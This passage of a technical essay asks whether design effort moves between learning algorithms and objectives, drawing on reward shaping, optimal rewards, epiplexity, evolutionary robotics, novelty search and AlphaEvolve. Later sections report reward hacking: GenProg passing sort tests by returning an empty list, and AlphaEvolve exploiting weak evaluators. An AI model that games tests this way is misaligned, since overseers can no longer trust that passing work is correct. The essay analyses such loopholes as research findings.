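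The robot's 20-bit table can be split between the reward and the planner in many ways. For example, we can put the whole table into the reward by giving 1 point for the listed action in each cell and 0 for any other. The planner then only has to choose the action with the highest immediate reward. This greedy planner is perfectly rational for this reward because it collects the maximum at every step. We can also put the whole table into the planner, which then follows it whatever the reward is, and set the reward to zero everywhere. Either way, the total is 20 bits plus a few instructions.

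The same is true of human behaviour. The simplest split of a person's policy is the simplest planner and reward that together produce it. Applying that planner to that reward gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into either of the two lopsided splits, so neither can be much longer than the simplest split. Mindermann and Armstrong have to assume a reasonable programming language, in which those few instructions are short, because one could invent a language that gives any particular split a one-character name.

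Total description length doesn't determine where the algorithm ends and the objective begins, so someone who claims that complexity has moved from the algorithm into the objective can sometimes make this true by moving the boundary. The claim has content only if the boundary is fixed by how people build the system, for instance by which file they edit for a new task.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that a sensible split, one that fits human judgements about what people want and when they make mistakes, is considerably longer than the lopsided ones. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible split has to get such details right. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and their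 judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A sensible split therefore involves many choices that can't be made from the behaviour alone.

But the sensible split could still be the shortest description. If something like goals and planning produces human behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour may contain those goals and that planning. For example, when the robot is in a building with a million cells, its policy table takes two million bits, whereas the planner and the goal cell take about 1,020. A reward that encodes the policy can then be short only if it contains the planner and the goal, plus some extra instructions, which makes it slightly longer than the sensible split. The complexity of human preferences and biases doesn't rule out the sensible split being shortest, because human behaviour is complicated too.

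Mindermann and Armstrong answer that a sensible split has to determine, as well as the behaviour, how far the person's choice in every situation falls short of what would be best for them. The lopsided splits give trivial answers to this, such as that the person never makes a mistake. The real answers take extra bits to specify unless a simple calculation can extract them from the behaviour, and people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding such a calculation. This argument is reasonable but not a refutation. If the shortest program for human behaviour contains a person's goals, it already contains most of the information about their mistakes, and nobody knows what that program looks like.

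One of Mindermann and Armstrong's results holds regardless of who is right about this. Any split of behaviour into a planner and a reward has a reversed version, with the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. A robot that wants to reach cell 7 and plans well behaves exactly like a robot that wants to avoid cell 7 and plans as badly as possible. The two descriptions have almost the same length, so even an observer with complete knowledge of the behaviour can't use simplicity to choose between them. A single bit is enough to specify which is right, but it has to come from an assumption about people, which Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption. The minimum specification effort here is therefore above zero, although it may be very low.

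### What bits leave out

Description length ignores how long a program takes to run. This matters little for ten cells but a great deal for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and that the training algorithm is also short. Yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any human. The bound for a training run implies that the network's description length can't exceed that of the rules, the algorithm and the seed by more than a constant, so AlphaZero has learned almost nothing as measured by *K*.

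An even shorter program would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. Its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, so it is useless in practice. What the network has learned about openings, tactics and the value of pieces adds little to *K*, but lets a computer choose a good move in a reasonable time.

Finzi and colleagues define a quantity for this kind of learned structure and call it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Let *X* be some data and *T* a limit on computing time. Consider all programs *P* that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit, and choose the one that minimises

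$$|P| + E\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the expected number of bits needed to write down the data with the program's help, which is small if its predictions are good. For the best program *P\**, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, and the second is their time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = E\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

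A sequence of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than one that treats each side as equally likely. A sequence that repeats 01 has little of either. Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks and estimated how much information the training had put into them. A rough version of this estimate is the area between the network's training loss curve and its final loss. If a network keeps improving for a long time, it has probably absorbed a lot of structure.

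They tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to rows of 64 cells and trained networks to predict the final row from the first. For each rule, they then estimated the epiplexity and entropy of 100 million symbols of output.

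With rule 15, the networks quickly learned to predict the result, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. With rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was as high as it could be and epiplexity was close to zero. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly during training, and epiplexity was high. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and interact when they meet, and a network can learn to recognise them. All three rules take 8 bits to specify and were applied the same number of times. You can therefore tell very little from the length of a specification about how much structure a limited learner has to acquire.

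More computing power can also reduce the structure that a learner needs. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that directly predicted the row after 64 steps with networks that first wrote out intermediate rows. With little computing power, direct prediction was better, and epiplexity rose as the networks learned more patterns. Above a certain amount, writing out the intermediate rows suddenly became better, and epiplexity fell sharply. The networks had probably learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly, much as the perfect chess program would.

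These experiments count against conservation for the computers people actually use. A short algorithm and a short objective can produce much more usable structure than they contain, and the extra structure comes from computing time, which requires no extra specification. Finzi and colleagues have proved part of this under standard cryptographic assumptions, by showing that a short program can turn a small random seed into a much longer string that looks completely random to any observer with realistic computing power. The claim that computation can also create structure without any fixed limit is a conjecture, which the automata make plausible. Epiplexity measures all the structure a learner absorbs, whether or not it helps with a particular task, so a high value doesn't guarantee the desired behaviour.

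Ignoring computing time also affects how we measure objectives. In a building with a million cells, a reward given only at the goal and a reward that falls with distance from the goal have similar description lengths, because a short program can calculate all the distances from the map. But a robot that looks only one step ahead can follow the distance-based reward straight to the goal, while the goal-only reward gives it no guidance until it happens to arrive.

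## Can a better reward make up for a weaker learner?

When a learner is as limited as the robot that looks only one step ahead, the reward that most plainly states what the designer wants may not be the one that produces the best behaviour. How much the two rewards differ depends on what the learner can't do.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise by separating two functions that usually coincide in reinforcement learning. One is the designer's own measure *U*, which scores the whole history *h* of an agent's life, for instance by counting how much food it ate. The other is the reward *R* that the agent learns from. The optimal reward is the one whose trained agent scores best on the designer's measure:

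$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} E\left[U(h) \mid h \sim \langle A(R), M \rangle\right]$$

Here *A(R)* is the agent learning from reward *R*, *M* is the environment, and 𝓡 is the set of rewards the designer considers. If 𝓡 includes a direct translation of *U*, the optimal reward by definition does at least as well as that translation.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues that a limited agent can do strictly better, by the designer's measure, when it is given a different reward to pursue. For an unlimited agent, Sorg, Singh and Lewis conjecture that the designer's measure is already the best reward. This follows almost directly from their definition of an unlimited agent, which can follow any rule from histories to actions, including the best one.

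### A bird that forgets where it has looked

In one of their experiments, a simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid whose three rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird learns a model of its environment and can plan as far ahead as necessary, but it observes only its own location, whether it is hungry, and whether there is a worm in its cell. It has no record of which corridors it has checked since its last meal.

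The designer's measure is the number of worms eaten. Sorg and colleagues searched for a better reward of the form

$$R(s, a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where *φ_E* is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took action *a* in state *s*. The second term is a bonus for doing things the bird hasn't done recently. They ran each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

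| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Learns from the designer's measure | 1 | 0 | 0.0086 |
| Learns from the best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 74.5 |
| Unlimited, with a memory of where it has looked | – | – | 115.3 |

With the designer's measure as its reward, the bird ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random. Presumably, once it found a worm, its model placed worms only at that spot, so it kept returning there while the next worm was in another corridor. The recency bonus made it visit all three corridors, and it reached about 65% of the unlimited agent's score.

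The reward grew by one term and one weight, which adds very few bits. The increase may be larger when measured in hours, because someone had to work out what this bird couldn't do and think of a bonus that would compensate. Finding the weights also took many simulations. In a similar experiment, where an agent had to open boxes to get food, Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions. But a computer did that search, and *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that improves the reward during the agent's lifetime. People still had to supply the designer's measure and the terms that the reward could contain.

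The bonus also describes a weakness of the agent, not a fact about the task, so designers may be able to reuse it. Sorg and colleagues tested this in two environments with an agent whose model couldn't represent certain places correctly. In one, two cells of a dark room looked identical to the agent, and in the other, a fan blew it away from the worm. They added a penalty for places where the model's predictions were poor and a small bonus for rarely tried actions. The same three rounded weights brought the agent to 99% of a near-optimal score in the dark room and 97% with the fan, compared with 15% and 41% for the designer's measure. Two small grids are limited evidence, but the result counts against strict conservation, which would require new work for each task.

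A reward that compensates for a learner's weakness can be a poor statement of the goal. In *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward encouraged eating worms and penalized eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences, because the agent had too little time to benefit from learning to fish. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward encouraged eating fish and penalized eating worms. A designer who kept the first reward but gave the agent a much longer life would be training it to avoid eating fish, the outcome the designer values most.

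### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

Reward shaping often goes wrong in this way by accident. Sorg recounts the case of a simulated bicycle whose designers added a small reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids such failures. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for every state, and adds to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* the term

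$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *γ*, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The reason it works is that nearly everything cancels when we add up these terms over a whole episode of *T* steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is zero where the episode ends, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping then changes every policy's score by the same amount, so the policies that were optimal before are still optimal. With *γ* = 1, a bicycle that rides in a circle gains nothing from shaping. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition to the reward can make a worse policy look best in some environments. Even so, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics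 have relied on hand-shaped rewards without this guarantee.

### A corridor of ten steps

Suppose a learner starts at the closed end of a corridor, in cell 0, and the goal is cell 10. The designer wants it to arrive quickly, so each move earns −1 until it gets there. Because every move earns the same reward, a learner with no other information can't tell which direction is right and moves at random. It takes 2*k* + 1 moves on average to get from cell *k* to cell *k* + 1 for the first time, because the learner often moves backward. The whole trip takes an average of 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19 = 100 moves.

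Now let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, with *γ* = 1. A step forward gives a reward of −1 + 1 = 0, and a step back gives −1 − 1 = −2. A learner that only compares the rewards for its two possible next steps walks straight to the goal in ten moves.

The designer could also supply less information by using a potential that rises only at a few evenly spaced markers. Ng and colleagues describe potentials based on subgoals like these, as well as on distance. Suppose the learner moves at random but never takes a step that lowers Φ. Each marker it reaches then acts like a wall behind it. With one marker halfway, each half takes 5² = 25 moves on average.

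| Markers between start and goal | Average moves to find the goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 9 | 10 |

So specification and search can replace each other, but not at a fixed rate. The first marker saves 50 moves, while going from four markers to nine saves only 10. In a corridor of 1,000 steps, the unguided walk would take a million moves and one marker would save half a million, although a learner that can make all million moves needs no markers.

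### When the reward contains the solution

Minus the distance is a special choice of potential, because it is also the optimal value function of the corridor. The optimal value function *V\*(s)* gives the highest expected total reward that any policy can collect from state *s*. Write *Q\*(s, a)* for the expected total if the learner takes action *a* first and acts optimally afterwards. If the designer sets Φ = *V\**, the expected shaped reward for an action is

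$$E\left[R + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)\right] = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

Suppose the reward is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. A learner that always takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward is then optimal in any environment, however long the task. It doesn't need to plan, because the reward already identifies the optimal actions.

Someone still has to find that solution. Sorg points out that finding the best shaping reward amounts to finding the optimal policy's value function. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) studies a setting in which an expert who already has the optimal policy and its value function designs rewards to speed up a learner. The value function for a corridor can be written on one line, but nobody can compute the one for chess in practice.

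Whatever the learner doesn't work out could go into the algorithm just as well as into the reward, which weakens the case for strict conservation even here, where it would be most plausible. Many algorithms, including Q-learning, keep a running estimate of *Q\** that starts from some initial values. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a shaped reward makes exactly the same updates as one with the plain reward whose initial values already include Φ. Whether the designer enriched the objective or the algorithm therefore depends only on how we choose to describe the design.

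Some learners can hardly use this kind of help. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if high rewards followed them. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) shows that potential-based shaping leaves the average update of such a method unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. From any state, the remaining shaping terms add up to the same total whichever action the learner takes, so on average they don't favour one action over another. A reward meant to help a weak learner therefore has to address that learner's particular weakness.

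### Weakness, not simplicity

Another experiment with the bird separates weakness from simplicity. This time the bird could always see the worm, but it planned only *d* moves ahead, and getting a worm could require planning up to eight. Sorg and colleagues tried every depth from 0 to 9 and searched for the best reward at each. From depth 8 onwards, the designer's measure was as good as any other reward. At intermediate depths, the recency bonus helped a lot, and a bird with it sometimes did as well as one that planned two moves further without it.

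The program is the same at every depth except for one number, so it is equally simple and generic at depth 3 and at depth 8. Its strength changes with depth, and so does the need for a richer reward. The stronger planner also uses more computing time. If it tried every sequence of its five actions, it would have to check 125 sequences at depth 3 and 390,625 at depth 8.

This suggests correcting the hypothesis to say that simplifying an algorithm increases the work of specification only if it also makes the algorithm weaker. Replacing a complicated controller with a short program that searches more thoroughly might well reduce that work. Richer rewards help most when the learner is good enough to use the extra guidance but not good enough to succeed without it, so they don't become steadily more useful as learners get weaker. At depth 0, the bird acted at random whatever its reward was, so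 no reward could help it.

### Telling the optimizer what the objective measures

*Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how much worse a language model does without a hint. The model rewrote short descriptions of pictures so that an image generator would produce better results. A separate program scored the images, and the model saw its earlier rewrites with their scores before proposing new ones. In one version of the experiment, the model also received a handwritten explanation of what the score measured and how to improve it. The other version was identical except that it left out the explanation.

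Without the explanation, the optimizer needed roughly twice as many rewrites to reach a similar score. On a measure of human preference, for example, it scored 1.144 after 160 rewrites, while the version with the explanation scored 1.147 after 80. On two other measures, how well the image matched the text and overall quality, it was still behind after twice as many rewrites. The same program scored both versions, so the objective was the same. People added a description of that objective that the optimizer could use directly.

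Kim and colleagues then recovered the loss without a handwritten explanation. The language model compares the best and worst rewrites so far, lists four guesses about what raises the score, and writes new candidates to test each guess. After 160 rewrites, this method matched the version with the handwritten explanation on all three measures. It also worked for the tastes of ten individual users, for whom tailored explanations would be hard to write in advance.

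The algorithm gained an extra step in each round, so some of the work moved from the specification into the algorithm. But Kim and colleagues had to write that step only once, as with the planner in the building with ten cells, whereas each score needed its own handwritten explanation. The comparison leaves out the work of building the scoring programs, which both versions needed.

### Goals that no reward can express

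So far, the designer's goal could always be written as a reward, and the only question was whether the learner could use it. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which this is true for rewards that depend only on the latest step.

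They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between lotteries over histories, and prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are the standard ones for rational choice under risk. The designer can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences, doesn't reverse a preference when both options are mixed with the same third one, and has a break-even point for any mixture of something better and something worse. The fifth concerns time. If the same step *t* comes before two histories, it multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor *γ(t)* that depends only on *t*. The value *u* of a history *h* with *t* in front of it is then

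$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Simple goals can break the fifth axiom. Suppose a guard robot makes two rounds, checks one door on each, and should check both door A and door B in either order. A then B should beat A then A, so the reward for checking B must be higher than the reward for checking A. But B then A should beat B then B, which requires the opposite. No reward that depends only on the latest check can meet both conditions, and a stronger learner wouldn't help. The designer can fix this by adding the last door checked to the state and rewarding the robot for checking the other one. The designer has to put this task knowledge into what the policy observes before any reward can use it.

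Limits on averages can break the axiom about mixing. Suppose a taxi may commit at most one traffic violation per trip on average. Route A earns 5 with no violations, and route B earns 10 with two, so the company prefers A. If the taxi instead tosses a coin before each trip and stays parked half the time, route B averages one violation, which is allowed, and earns 5 on average, against 2.5 for route A. The company now prefers B. A reward with a fixed fine for each violation can't reproduce this switch, because it favours the same route with or without the coin.

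*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) shows how to handle many goals that involve risk or constraints by adding a running record of past rewards to the state and using an algorithm that tracks the whole distribution of total reward instead of only its average. For such goals, a richer reward alone is not enough, and the extra complexity has to go into the state or the algorithm.

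## Where did the design effort go in evolutionary computation?

Evolutionary computation saves designers from writing solutions, but much of the saved effort has gone into scoring candidates and arranging their trials. That effort varies a lot, even between projects that use nearly the same algorithm on similar tasks, and some of the best results came from objectives that contained less task knowledge.

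### A loop that receives only scores

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys research on evolving robot controllers. The designer starts with a population of controllers, often neural networks with random weights. Each controller drives a robot for a trial period, and the fitness function scores the result. A genetic algorithm then copies the highest-scoring controllers, changes the copies slightly at random, and sometimes combines parts of two parents. The process repeats with the new population for many generations until a controller does the task well enough.

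The genetic algorithm receives only a list of candidates and a score for each, so it works equally well for a robot's gait, a telescope lens or a sorting program. Nelson and colleagues think the fitness function contains the most explicit knowledge of how to solve the task, though they acknowledge that designers also add knowledge when choosing sensors, motors, arenas and starting positions.

They also measure progress by how little of this knowledge a project needs. They would not consider it a real advance to halve the computing time for evolving a light-seeking robot, but they would consider it one to evolve a similar behaviour from much less prior knowledge. If strict conservation were true, nobody could make this kind of progress without doing extra work on the algorithm.

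### Seven ways to score a light-seeking robot

The survey sorts fitness functions into seven classes by how much the designer has to know about the solution in advance. For a robot that has to reach a lamp, they might look like this:

| Class | Prior knowledge | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Matching the motor commands of a person who steered the robot to the lamp |
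| Behavioural | High | Turning left when the left sensor receives more light, and right when the right one does |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | Moving at all, then (in later generations) facing the lamp, and finally reaching it |
| Tailored | Moderate | Reaching the lamp, plus a bonus for facing it or ending up close to it |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Reaching the lamp, which starts nearby in an empty pen and later stands behind walls |
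| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Reaching the lamp while a rival robot may push it aside |
| Aggregate | Very low | Reaching the lamp by any means |

Evolution saves the designer very little work when it relies on training data, because anyone who knows enough to produce good examples for every situation could use that knowledge to write a conventional controller. A behavioural fitness function doesn't save much more, because the designer still works out the steering rule and then writes it into the score instead of the controller. These two classes come closest to strict conservation of specification effort.

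A tailored fitness function can contain more knowledge than it appears to. A bonus for ending up close to a lamp assumes that being closer is better, which is false if a wall stands between the robot and the lamp. In competition, by contrast, the task gets harder as the rivals improve, without anyone rewriting the fitness function.

Watson and colleagues evolved eight robots in a pen using an aggregate fitness function, which gave points for reaching the lamp but none for getting closer. Other researchers gave robots with similarly simple tasks elaborate functions that favoured a known solution. Behavioural and tailored functions were by far the most common in the survey, and designers arrived at them by trial and error. So the amount of knowledge in the objective depended heavily on the designer, even when the evolutionary loop was essentially the same.

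More complicated behaviour didn't consistently require more knowledge either. The most complex behaviours in the survey combined three or four simpler ones, and three of the four papers that Nelson and colleagues cite for them used fitness functions with relatively little prior knowledge. This fits the claim that there is no regular relation better than it fits strict conservation. However, Nelson and colleagues also note that researchers rarely publish failures, so many projects with sparse objectives may have failed without being reported.

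### When every robot scores zero

Aggregate functions have a weakness called the bootstrap problem. If no controller in the first population reaches the lamp, they all score zero, and the genetic algorithm has no basis for selecting among them.

Suppose a random controller reaches the lamp with probability *p*, and there are *N* controllers in the population. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is

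$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

In a small pen, the probability *p* that a random controller succeeds might be 1 in 20, so a first generation of 100 controllers would contain at least one success 99.4% of the time. In a large building with many walls, *p* might be one in a million, and only about one random population in 10,000 would contain a success. Until a success appears, selection picks controllers at random.

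The designer can get evolution started by adding a distance bonus, which puts knowledge into the objective, or by moving the lamp closer for the first few generations, which puts it into the environment. Nelson and colleagues suggest using a tailored function until the robots can do the task, even if badly, then switching to an aggregate function and letting the robots compete. All of this supports the view that design effort is relocated, to the environment as well as to the objective.

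A designer with enough computing power could also keep the objective unchanged and use a larger population. When *p* is one in a million, a population of about 693,000 random controllers has an even chance of containing a success. Testing that many is infeasible with physical robots but possible in a fast simulation. The computer then does work that the designer would otherwise have done, which strict conservation doesn't allow for.

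Designers also have a reason to accept the bootstrap problem. Nelson and colleagues argue that for truly complex behaviour, behavioural and incremental fitness functions mainly optimise strategies that people have already designed. A designer who wants a strategy nobody has thought of therefore has to score the result and leave the method open.

### Two comparisons of fitness functions

Divband Soorati and Hamann (2015), in *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*, compared four of the seven classes of fitness function. They evolved simulated robots with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small neural networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations. The tasks included avoiding obstacles and returning to a goal, once or periodically. They examined how quickly evolution converged with each class and how well the best controllers could adapt,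 and compared controllers across the classes. They concluded that putting more prior knowledge into the fitness function can make a task simpler.

This confirms that knowledge in an objective can replace some search, as the markers did in the corridor of ten steps. But the algorithm was the same throughout, so this doesn't test conservation. Testing it would require simplifying the algorithm and measuring how much knowledge the fitness function then needed to restore the same performance.

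Adding knowledge to the objective doesn't reliably improve performance, either. In *Investigating an A star Algorithm Based Fitness Function* (2018), researchers evolved both the bodies and the controllers of robots that had to navigate around obstacles. One fitness function used only distance, and the other used A*, a standard algorithm for finding short routes. Using A* puts a planner into the objective, much as a designer could for the building with ten cells. The A* function produced fitter robots in most cases, but its performance varied so much that the researchers called the results inconclusive. If effort on the objective improved performance by a predictable amount, adding a planner should have made a clearer difference.

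### Leaving the goal out of the objective

A fitness function can also lead evolution away from the goal, in which case researchers call it deceptive. For example, robots in a maze might score more points the shorter their straight-line distance to the exit. If a dead end runs almost up to the exit, robots in the dead end will score well, and evolution will keep copying them. Robots that set off along the correct route may score badly because it first leads away from the exit.

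Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried removing the goal from the score altogether. In their method, novelty search, a robot scores well if it does something that earlier robots haven't done. The designer chooses a way to describe behaviour and a distance between any two behaviours. The novelty of a robot with behaviour *x* is its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of past ones:

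$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here *μᵢ* is the *i*-th most similar behaviour. For the mazes, Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour only by its end point, and compared two behaviours by the squared distance between their end points. A robot that stopped somewhere new scored higher than one that stopped in a crowded corner, wherever the exit was.

They compared this with a fitness function that rewarded ending near the exit. Both versions used NEAT with the same settings. They also ran NEAT with random scores as a check.

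| Maze | Runs solved with distance to the exit | Runs solved with novelty | Runs solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed so that robots can leave | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

Even in the medium maze, where novelty search and rewarding progress towards the goal both always succeeded, novelty search needed only about a third as many trials. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports a similar pattern. Rewarding progress worked in all 50 runs in the medium maze but in none of the 50 runs in each of two harder mazes. Novelty search solved one of the harder mazes in 14 of 50 runs.

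The hard maze experiment is strong evidence against strict conservation of specification effort. Lehman and Stanley kept the evolutionary algorithm and the task the same, removed the exit's location from the objective, and got a far better result. They did add an archive and a distance calculation, but other projects can reuse both.

Some task knowledge remained, however. Lehman and Stanley say that the novelty measure has to suit the domain, and they chose end points because the task was to reach a place. They also tested how carefully a designer has to choose. Recording each robot's position 200 times during the trial instead of once at the end made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into a four-by-four grid, so that the measure could distinguish only 16 behaviours, made the search take about three times as long, but it still worked. The search did poorly when they described each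 robot by its distance from the exit, which treats places on opposite sides of the exit as the same. Only 11 of those 40 runs succeeded.

*Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics* (2010) objects that novelty search relies on a lot of prior knowledge, because each robot has to know its position and where all the earlier robots ended up. Its alternative rewards a robot for a rich variety of sensations and movements, which the robot can measure itself. But this works only in surroundings that offer some variety, so the designer has to provide an interesting environment.

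The maze walls were also a source of knowledge. Inside a closed maze, a robot that keeps ending up in new places has to learn to get past obstacles. Once robots could leave, they could score well by wandering off in a slightly different direction each time, without learning anything about the maze. The walls were part of the task, not something Lehman and Stanley added to help novelty search, so the designer got this help without extra effort.

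Lehman and Stanley also moved the statement of the goal from the training objective to the choice among candidates, which is one of the five places where task knowledge can go. Novelty search doesn't stop when a robot reaches the exit, so someone has to write a test that recognises success. This supports both relocation and the floor, because without that test the method would produce thousands of different robots and no indication of which one people wanted.

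Other researchers tried to make the measure of behaviour independent of the task as well. In *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (2013), a group of robots had to gather in one place. By generation 20, novelty search with all but one of the generic measures was ahead of fitness-based evolution, even though the fitness function wasn't deceptive and almost always led to good solutions in the end. According to *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), earlier studies had found that novelty search did worse than an ordinary fitness function on tasks without deception. So stating the goal in the objective can be anything from very useful to harmful, depending on the task.

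A review, *Beyond black-box optimization*, places such methods in a wider scheme that separates "goal refiners", which change what counts as a good solution, from "process helpers", which only make good solutions easier to find. It also separates aids that require knowledge of how to solve the task from aids that don't. The review found many process helpers that need no such knowledge, and describes them as a step towards fully automated design of robot behaviour. Because designers can reuse them, these helpers reduce the work per task, contrary to strict conservation, although they don't reduce the work of defining a good solution.

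### Loopholes and their repair

That work is often harder than designers expect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolutionary experiments surprised them. Many of the stories describe reward hacking.

Krcah wanted to breed simulated creatures, made of blocks, that could jump, and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that stood still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, so that a motionless tower would score nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored almost ten times as well. Each was a long pole with a heavy head. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled over, which swung the foot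 high into the air without the creature having to jump.

Another story is about GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. Its fitness function is the number of tests the repaired software passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order.

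The tests would probably have been good enough for a human programmer, who would hardly have submitted that repair. Lehman and colleagues observe that people write tests with human programmers in mind, who already know that a sorted list should contain the original numbers. When a generic search replaces the programmer, someone has to state this requirement. The missing line of code is therefore a particularly clear case of design effort moving into the objective, since the programmer used to supply the knowledge without being asked.

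The repair is short, as it was for the robot that lifted the ball on its racket instead of bouncing it, but someone first has to notice that the high score comes from a loophole. Krcah discovered the toppling poles, which the first repair had made possible, only by watching them. William Punch worked with physicists who were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and evolution put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but evolution produced another impossible arrangement, and they ended the collaboration.

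We can't estimate from this collection how common such failures are, because its organisers chose the best stories from 90 submissions. The stories do show that an objective can work for one way of producing solutions and fail for another, even on the same task.

### A few hours per mathematical problem

Today's evolutionary systems can use a language model to make the changes that older ones made at random. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) tested one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, on 67 mathematical problems. In most, the goal was to find an object with some extreme property, such as a dense packing of shapes. The user supplies a simple starting program, advice in ordinary language, and an evaluator that scores each new program. A language model then repeatedly rewrites the higher-scoring programs.

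AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the 67 problems and improved on several. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, and Georgiev and colleagues expect that an equivalent traditional set-up, starting without prior knowledge or code, would typically take significantly longer. They didn't time the alternative, but they are experienced mathematicians and their estimate is plausible. If effort is measured in hours, the estimate counts against strict conservation. It is compatible with relocation, because the language model supplies knowledge of mathematics and programming that a designer would once have had to build in. People produced that knowledge too, but they didn't have to do it again for each problem.

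It mattered how those few hours were used. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of evaluator critical, since the search sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions unless the evaluator discouraged them. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Scoring arrangements by the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful than counting the cylinders that touch, because a count doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless arrangement. This is a milder form of the bootstrap problem, with a similar remedy.

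Some evaluators also had loopholes, which AlphaEvolve exploited. For instance, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at certain points, a program can score well with a function that is negative between them. The fix, as with GenProg, is to make the objective more exact.

Expert knowledge also entered through the advice. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better in the hands of an expert on the problem than with other users. Their clearest example is about Nikodym sets. Take a plane whose coordinates come from a finite number system with *q* elements, so that it has *q*² points. In a Nikodym set, every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. When *q* is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to build one with about

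$$q^2 - q^{3/2}$$

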